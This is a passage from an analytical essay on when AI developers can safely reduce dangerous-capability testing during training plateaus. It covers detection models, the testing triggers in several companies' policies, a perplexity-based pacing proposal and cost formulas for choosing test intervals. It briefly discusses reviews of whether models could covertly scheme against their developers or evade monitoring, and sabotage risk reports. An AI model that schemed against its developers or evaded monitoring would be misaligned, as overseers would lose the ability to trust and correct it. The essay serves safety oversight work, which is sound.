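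That result holds only if the developer knows how long the steps usually take. If the developer is very unsure of the steps' rate, and gives it a Gamma distribution with six prior months, the six-month chance falls from 25% at the start to 21% after a flat year. The longer wait makes it more likely that the first step is complete, but also that both steps are slow.

A new recipe makes *λ* unknown again. If the old record is not evidence about the new recipe, *T* returns to zero and the six-month chance of a breakout goes from 20% back to 33%. A developer who switches to an unrelated recipe every three months has a 59% chance of at least one breakout in a year, compared with 50% for a single recipe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a rapid rise across models on FrontierMath, where OpenAI's o3 scored 25% within months of the test's release, when the previous best was 2%.

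A full restart is often too pessimistic. A new random start is hardly a new recipe, and most of the old record may still be relevant after a small change to the batch size. If the developer thinks half of the flat year still applies, *T* becomes six and the chance is 25%.

### The case for taking plateaus seriously

A fair objection to this caution is that it makes the claim of danger untestable. If a rising score means danger and a flat score means hidden danger, no result could count against the claim. The same reasoning would justify testing every model indefinitely for every dangerous capability. Some plateaus are real limits on capability, and a developer who treats every plateau as a threat will have less time to test the models that are improving.

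Flat records can be strong evidence when they come from many different attempts. Suppose ten different recipes each stay flat for a year. If all ten have the same breakout rate because the obstacle lies in the task, the developer has 120 flat months of evidence, and the chance of a breakout in any one recipe over the next six months is 4%. If the recipes have nothing in common, the chance is 20% for each of the ten and 33% for an untried eleventh. The truth is probably somewhere in between, but flat results from ten varied recipes are much stronger evidence than those from ten copies of the same run.

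If a rise in the curve would increase a developer's risk estimate, a plateau has to lower it, although the change may be small. Under probability theory, the estimate before a test has to equal the average of the estimates that would follow each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. Suppose the estimate is 20%, and there is a 25% chance of a rise that would increase it to 50%. A plateau must then lower it to 10%.

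How much a plateau should lower the estimated risk depends on whether the test would have detected an improvement. The developer can check this by seeing whether a stronger model or a human expert scores higher on it. If the result stays flat when the developer varies the tools, prompts and computing time, poor elicitation is a less likely explanation. The developer should write down beforehand which results would lower the risk estimate and by how much, since it is easy to find a new excuse afterwards.

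In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had access to the internet, and others also had language models, in some cases with biological safeguards removed. Before seeing the results, 77 forecasters predicted them and said how different outcomes would affect their estimates of biological risk.

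The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with language models to complete all three tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The median estimate of the risk that humans would cause a large disease outbreak in 2028 then fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. Their median estimate would rise to 0.7% if a later trial showed a fivefold benefit from language models. The claim of danger was testable and the result counted against it, but the trial used models from mid-2025 and doesn't show how useful later ones are.

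A reassuring result usually supports a narrow claim better than a broad one. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines the evidence that a model could not secretly work against its developers. The reviewers asked whether each test result was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They found moderate evidence that current models do not reliably show the behaviours in one set of tests, but only weak evidence that the model lacked the stealth of top human experts.

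### Models of detection and their track record

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, ask what happens when some levels of danger get much less testing than others. They place danger on a single scale from 0 to 10. A set of tests has a detection rate *r* at each level, and the evaluator reports the highest level that any test detects. If *r* is constant, the chance that the tests miss a model's crossing of a threshold *y** when its true level is *y* is

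e^(−*r*(*y* − *y**))

In the example, the threshold is 5 and the true level eventually reaches 10. With even coverage, the weaker of two test suites misses the crossing just under 10% of the time. If its detection rate drops sharply above level 6, it misses the crossing about 40% of the time. If the threshold lies in the poorly tested range, each suite misses the crossing more than 80% of the time.

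Sparse testing can also create a plateau in this model. Suppose *r* is 2 up to level 6 and 0.1 above it. As the true danger rises from 6 to 10, the average reported level rises only from 5.5 to 6.4. Bova and colleagues describe a similar case where measured progress slows while funding for new tests falls, and conclude that it would be hard to tell whether a real slowdown or the lack of new tests was responsible. When measured danger is rising slowly and steadily, they recommend writing new tests near the threshold and recording in advance what results to expect if the current estimate is accurate and what to expect if it is too low.

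Their numbers are illustrative. They leave false alarms out of the model and assume that one scale can describe every danger. They did not apply the model to a real set of tests because they found the detection rates too hard to work out.

Other methods forecast a dangerous capability from easier measurements. Human trials can take months, so *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes predicting how much a model helps people cause harm from a weighted sum of its public benchmark scores. That would save time, but the forecast would plateau once those benchmarks saturated.

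In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast AI agents' scores on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, by extrapolating from release dates to chatbot ratings and from those ratings to scores. They predicted that the best agents would score 66% in January 2026 with strong elicitation and 55% with a simple scaffold. But Claude Opus 4.6, whose *System Card* (2026) Anthropic published in February 2026, solved every challenge in a 35-task subset, according to *Section 3*, a web summary of a later Anthropic system card. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method left out recent gains from longer reasoning and might be too conservative.

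Experts have also underestimated how quickly AI would improve. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts and 22 top general forecasters. Most expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. In the laboratory trial, forecasters made the opposite mistake, expecting models from about the same period to help far more than they did. Advising on an experiment is a different skill from helping a novice carry one out, so forecasters can underestimate AI at one and overestimate it at the other.

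## When capability monitoring can relax

With the invented numbers, three flat months lower the developer's estimated chance that a dangerous skill will appear within six months from 27% to 14%. The developer could reasonably want to spend less on testing. How much less depends on which monitoring it cuts and how long a mistake would go unnoticed.

### Four ways to relax

The mildest way to relax monitoring is to run the same tests less often. If the plateau ends, the developer finds out later, but the next test should still show it.

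A developer can also switch to cheaper tests, for example by replacing a mock attack run by security experts with automatically graded tasks. The cheaper test may miss a change that the expensive one would catch, so the developer needs a rule for when to bring the expensive test back. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework combines automated tests with "deep dives" that can involve outside experts.

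Dropping a risk area is more serious, because no scheduled test would reveal that the decision was wrong. In the same version of its framework, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion and left it to other policies, such as its limits on political campaigning. OpenAI did not base that change on a plateau.

Finally, a developer could lift safeguards, such as the filters that block requests for attack code. A mistake here can hurt people immediately. The need for safeguards depends on how capable a model is, and a plateau shows only that its capability has stopped changing. A model stuck at 97 successful break-ins out of 100 needs as much protection as it did when it first reached that level. A plateau also isn't enough reason to drop a risk area from monitoring, which makes sense only if the skill is far too weak to matter and no likely change in training would bring it close. By itself, a plateau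 can justify only less frequent or cheaper testing.

### The cost of waiting

Suppose a capability doubles every *D* months. If it measures *H*₀ at one test, then *t* months later it has reached

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*D*)

With tests *T* months apart, a capability that doubles every *D* months can grow by a factor of 2^(*T*/*D*) between tests. The table uses doubling times of 3.6 months, which Faisal relays as the recent figure for METR's time horizons, and 7 months, from METR's older trend.

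| Time between tests | Unseen growth, doubling every 3.6 months | Unseen growth, doubling every 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 week | 1.05 times | 1.02 times |
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times |

At the faster rate, a model family with a time horizon of one working week at one six-monthly test would pass three working weeks before the next. A year between tests allows three times as much growth as it did on the older trend, so a testing schedule that was sensible in 2024 may be too slow now.

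The formula also gives the longest safe interval. If the dangerous level is *M* times the last measured level, and the developer needs *L* months to run the tests and strengthen its safeguards, then

*T* = *D* × log₂(*M*) − *L*

Suppose the dangerous level is four times the current one, *D* is 3.6 months and *L* is three months. The developer can wait 4.2 months between tests. If the dangerous level is only 1.5 times the current one, the formula gives about −0.9 months, so the developer should already have started on the safeguards.

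In these formulas, a plateau means a larger *D*. If the skill has stopped growing, *D* is infinite and waiting does no harm. But the developer should use the fastest growth that the data can't rule out. In the invented run, the average success rates in the two halves of the plateau could differ by 3.5 percentage points without the difference being detectable, and the midpoints of those halves are only six and a half weeks apart. A rise from 10.25% to 13.75% in that time means doubling about every three and a half months. Fitting a line through all 13 weekly results raises the shortest doubling time that can't be ruled out to only about four months. The plateau therefore doesn't rule out growth nearly as fast as METR's current trend.

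The formula assumes smooth growth, so a sudden jump after a plateau would break it. In Sun and colleagues' puzzle experiment, the model jumped to solving nearly every puzzle it had been failing, which no doubling time estimated from the plateau would have predicted. In such a case, regular testing only limits how long the new skill goes unnoticed, to half the testing interval on average and the full interval at worst.

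### What triggers a test now

Anthropic once had an unusually explicit rule for when to repeat capability testing. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. A fourfold rise in effective compute or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements met that standard. Below it, "no further testing is necessary", although the officer responsible for the policy could still order an assessment.

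Effective compute measures performance. A fourfold rise means the model has improved on relevant tasks as much as it would have if the developer had trained the baseline model with four times the compute. If performance stays flat, so does effective compute, however much compute the training uses. The hypothetical run quadrupled its total compute during the plateau, but its effective compute did not rise on the run's own test. The rule therefore allowed a plateau to delay testing, though only for six months.

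Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining. It measured later improvements in calendar time because it had no better metric, so the six-month limit had to cover most of the gains from new tools, prompts and fine-tuning. The rule applied to existing models as well as new ones, which makes sense because outside tools can improve a finished model.

The limit was originally three months. Anthropic extended it in October 2024, after finishing one set of evaluations three days late. The company said the extra time had improved elicitation and that a longer interval would avoid rushed work. Some of its earlier tests had left out basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step.

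This is a good argument if rushed tests miss enough. Suppose each test misses a dangerous skill with probability *m*, independently of the others. The average delay before detection is

*T* × (1/2 + *m*/(1 − *m*))

If rushed quarterly tests miss the skill half the time, they detect it an average of 4.5 months after it appears. Careful six-monthly tests that miss it 10% of the time detect it sooner, after about 3.7 months. But if the quarterly tests miss it only 20% of the time, they are faster, at about 2.3 months.

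Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, commits the company to a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models' capabilities, its safeguards and the overall level of risk. The policy has no compute trigger, but Anthropic must publish an extra analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks. A plateau would remove the need for these extra analyses, but not for the regular reports.

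However, the schedule is for reports, and Anthropic no longer gives an equivalent rule for when to test a model during training. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI considers the reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on the company's own account. GovAI also worries that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their commitments.

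A slowdown has a more direct effect on Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Under the July version, constant or slowing overall progress would not meet the threshold, even if Anthropic estimated that progress would be far slower without AI. Anthropic reasons that whatever is holding progress back might continue to offset AI's contribution. That may be true, but it depends on the obstacle lasting, and the invented developer's argument has the same weakness.

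In November, Anthropic decided that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's statement that it based the decision on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, had said that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. So Anthropic became more cautious because of a forecast, before a test of any one model required it. A developer who relaxes testing because of a plateau is also relying on a forecast, but being wrong is more dangerous in that case.

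Other developers have also moved from numerical triggers for testing toward judgement. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework called for testing after every twofold rise in effective compute, and in 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold rise and every three months of fine-tuning. OpenAI's 2025 version instead covers new frontier models, agents that substantially advance the frontier, significant changes in how people can use a model, and updates with unexpectedly large gains.

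The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires a full assessment before a model's release and lighter evaluations at trigger points during its life. A company can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development or wider access, among other things. It must also update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, but can skip an update if the model's capabilities, behaviour and uses have not changed.

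The Code also relaxes its requirements for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed an assessment. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on suitable lightweight tests, apart from a negligible margin, and must have no known differences that would increase the risk. This is reasonable if the tests can still distinguish more capable models from less capable ones. But if the old model scored 97 out of 100, a new model that is much better at carrying out attacks could easily score 97 too. The Code reduces this risk by requiring state-of-the-art tests, but someone still has to check that those tests leave room for higher scores.

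| Policy | What triggers a new assessment or report | What a flat score can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Fourfold effective compute or six months of other improvements | Delay the assessment, for up to six months |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Every three to six months, or a model with significantly greater capability or risk | Avoid extra analyses between reports |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A new frontier model, a major change in use or an unexpectedly large gain | Let an ordinary update go without a new assessment |
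| Google, 2026 | A first external release, or a material increase in a later version | Let a later version skip the full assessment |
| EU Code, 2025 | Trigger points, release and six-monthly updates | Excuse some updates and reduce the work for similar models |

None of these policies gives a plateau as a reason to stop testing, but all of them allow some reduction in the work when tests find no improvement. How safe that is depends on how good those tests are.

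### The proposal to pace AI by perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring progress with perplexity, which is another way of expressing a model's loss in predicting text. If the average loss per token is *L*, in natural logarithms, the perplexity is e^*L*. A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

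*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) quotes Pachocki's plan for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, they proposed "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and safeguards before each new capability threshold. Downes thought this amounted to having no limits.

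A slow training curve can speed up, as OpenAI's did in 2026. The company published the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample from its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, so three years of progress at the old rate would take only five months at the new one. Pretraining at OpenAI had therefore not reached a lasting limit in late 2024, and anyone who had planned a testing schedule around the slow part of the curve would have needed a new one by spring 2026.

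Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve. He considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But pretraining loss does not measure what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning.

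凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's comparison of models' loss with their scores on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but a lower score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

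Kaplan also objected that developers could easily game the measure by changing the training so that the reported loss got worse without making the model any weaker. If a limit applied only to pretraining, they would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make models depart from what people intend. 凤凰网科技 reports that he would also track finished models' overall capability, their ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

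Pachocki had already acknowledged some of these problems. Larsen and colleagues list four that he named: losses are hard to compare between companies, they don't correspond to particular dangers, they don't reflect progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low they can go. Larsen and colleagues add that a developer could train a very capable model that never used the letter Z, which would presumably predict ordinary text badly. They would still welcome a limit on perplexity, but prefer other ways of slowing progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise considers perplexity a good candidate as one of several measures.

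Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that among reasoning models anyone can download, scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose 52% as fast at a fixed perplexity as at the frontier, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If the same ratio applied to time horizons, a doubling time of 3.6 months at the frontier would become about 7 months at a fixed perplexity. A developer who saw a flat perplexity curve and waited six months to test would then miss a roughly 1.8-fold increase in time horizon. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' models, especially if a limit on perplexity pushed those companies to concentrate on other kinds of training.

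Perplexity is more useful as a reason to test sooner than as a reason to wait. A sudden fall in loss is a sign of a stronger model, even if nobody yet knows what it can do. Capabilities can still improve through reinforcement learning, tools and longer reasoning when the loss is flat.

### Balancing costs, false alarms and delay

Tests cost money, and every false alarm costs more. Suppose each test costs *c*, including the average cost of its false alarms. A dangerous skill appears at a rate of *λ* per month, and each month that it goes unnoticed costs *h*. The average delay is *T*/2, so the total monthly cost is

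*c*/*T* + *λhT*/2

This is lowest when

*T* = √(2*c*/(*λh*))

The best interval between tests is inversely proportional to the square root of the risk. If a plateau halves *λ*, the interval grows by a factor of only 1.4, so a developer that was right to test weekly should now test about every ten days. Moving from weekly to quarterly tests makes the interval 13 times longer, which would make sense only if the plateau had cut the risk by a factor of 169. These ratios don't depend on *c* or *h*, which helps because nobody can estimate *h* reliably.

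The formula can also show why cheap and expensive tests need different schedules. Suppose *λ* is 2% a month and *h* is $1 million.

| Type of test | Cost, including false alarms | Best interval before the plateau | Best interval if the plateau halves the risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 automated break-ins | $1,500 | 12 days | 17 days |
| Large trial with human participants | $500,000 | 7 months | 10 months |

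The automated test's $1,500 cost assumes $10 per attempt, the average in AISI's runs with a large token budget, plus $500 for false alarms. The plateau saves the developer far more on human trials than on automated tests. The model makes long intervals look better than they should because it treats every month of delay as equally harmful. If the monthly harm instead starts at zero and grows steadily while the skill goes unnoticed, halving the risk lengthens the best interval by only 26%.

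A developer can often reduce false alarms without testing less. Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 break-in tasks each week and investigates whenever it succeeds at 18 or more. If the model's true success rate is 12%, it will reach that score by chance two or three times a year. If the developer instead responds to such a score by repeating the test on 100 new tasks, and investigates only if the second score also reaches 18, it can expect a false alarm about once in seven years. If the true rate doubled to 24%, this procedure would still catch the change in the first week almost 90% of the time.

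### Conditions for testing less often

A developer should meet the six conditions in the table before relaxing tests because of a plateau. Each condition needs a check that could fail and an event that would cancel the relaxation even if the main score stayed flat.

| Condition | How to test it | What would cancel it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Room left on the scale | A stronger model or human expert scores clearly higher | Top scores bunch near the maximum, or the unsolved tasks prove faulty |
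| Finer scoring is flat too | Count completed steps and plot rare successes on a logarithmic axis | Partial progress rises, or a task that always failed produces a success |
| Anchored opponents | Test against frozen old opponents and some from outside the training pool | The model does better against any of them |
| Strong elicitation | Try better tools, a much larger token budget and fine-tuning on worked examples | Any of these raises the score, or a better public tool appears |
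| Unchanged recipe | Log every change to the data, reward, algorithm, model and settings | A change of recipe, or much faster use of compute |
| No hidden progress | Track plausible ingredients of the skill and look for late jumps in similar runs | An ingredient improves, or a similar run jumps |

The last condition is the hardest to meet. No published method reliably detects an approaching jump in a complex skill. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists the possibility that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" among its limitations. A developer should therefore keep running at least a small test often, however good the other evidence is.

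Outsiders would struggle to verify several of the conditions, especially that the training recipe has not changed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) advocates embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access similar to an employee's, and reports that Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators could read the training logs and notice a change of recipe between scheduled tests.

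Meeting all six conditions does not justify an indefinite pause in testing. The developer should set the new interval between tests in advance, along with the result that would end it. A model's tools can still improve after its training has ended, so it needs new tests when better tools arrive, and perhaps once or twice a year in case the developer has missed any.

### The run stuck at 12%

Under these conditions, the hypothetical developer should not yet test less often. The scale has plenty of room above 12%, provided that a human expert can complete some of the 88 failing tasks, and the recipe has stayed the same for three months. But the developer has not shown that the finer scores are flat, has no fixed opponent if it retrains the defending program every week, and has tried only one token budget. If AISI's results apply here, a larger budget alone could double the success rate. Nobody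 has looked inside the model for components of a better attack, either.

Most of this is easy to fix. The developer can count completed steps in its existing records, run the newest attacker against the defender from three months ago, and allow 50 million tokens per attempt. If the model succeeds more often in either test, or completes more steps than it used to, the plateau doesn't justify waiting.

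Suppose instead that all the results come back flat and the estimated risk over six months falls from 27% to about 8%. By the square-root rule, the developer could run the weekly test about once every two weeks instead. It could also postpone an expensive exercise with outside experts. Quarterly tests would still not be worth the savings. At $10 per attempt, they would save about $48,000 a year compared with weekly tests, but a new skill could go unnoticed for almost three months.

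The developer should go back to weekly tests when it changes the reward or gives the model better tools, without waiting for the score to change. It should also test the model against typical real defences before any release.

### The exhausted benchmark

A model that scores 97 out of 100 fails the first condition, so its plateau doesn't justify less testing overall. The developer can still run this benchmark less often, because another score of 97 would add almost no information. Occasional runs are still useful to check that an update hasn't broken the model or the testing software. The time saved should go into harder tasks, including some that the current model fails.

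Harder test tasks may take months to build. Until they are ready, the developer cannot rule out any level of danger above what the old test could measure. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to treat a model as having passed a threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it. That is a sensible default whenever a test has become too easy to measure a model's limits, even though it will sometimes impose safeguards on a model that doesn't need them.

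After Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of Anthropic's AI research tests, the company still judged the model to be below the threshold, but acknowledged that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which its policy required only above the threshold. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that by the end of November 2026 the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.
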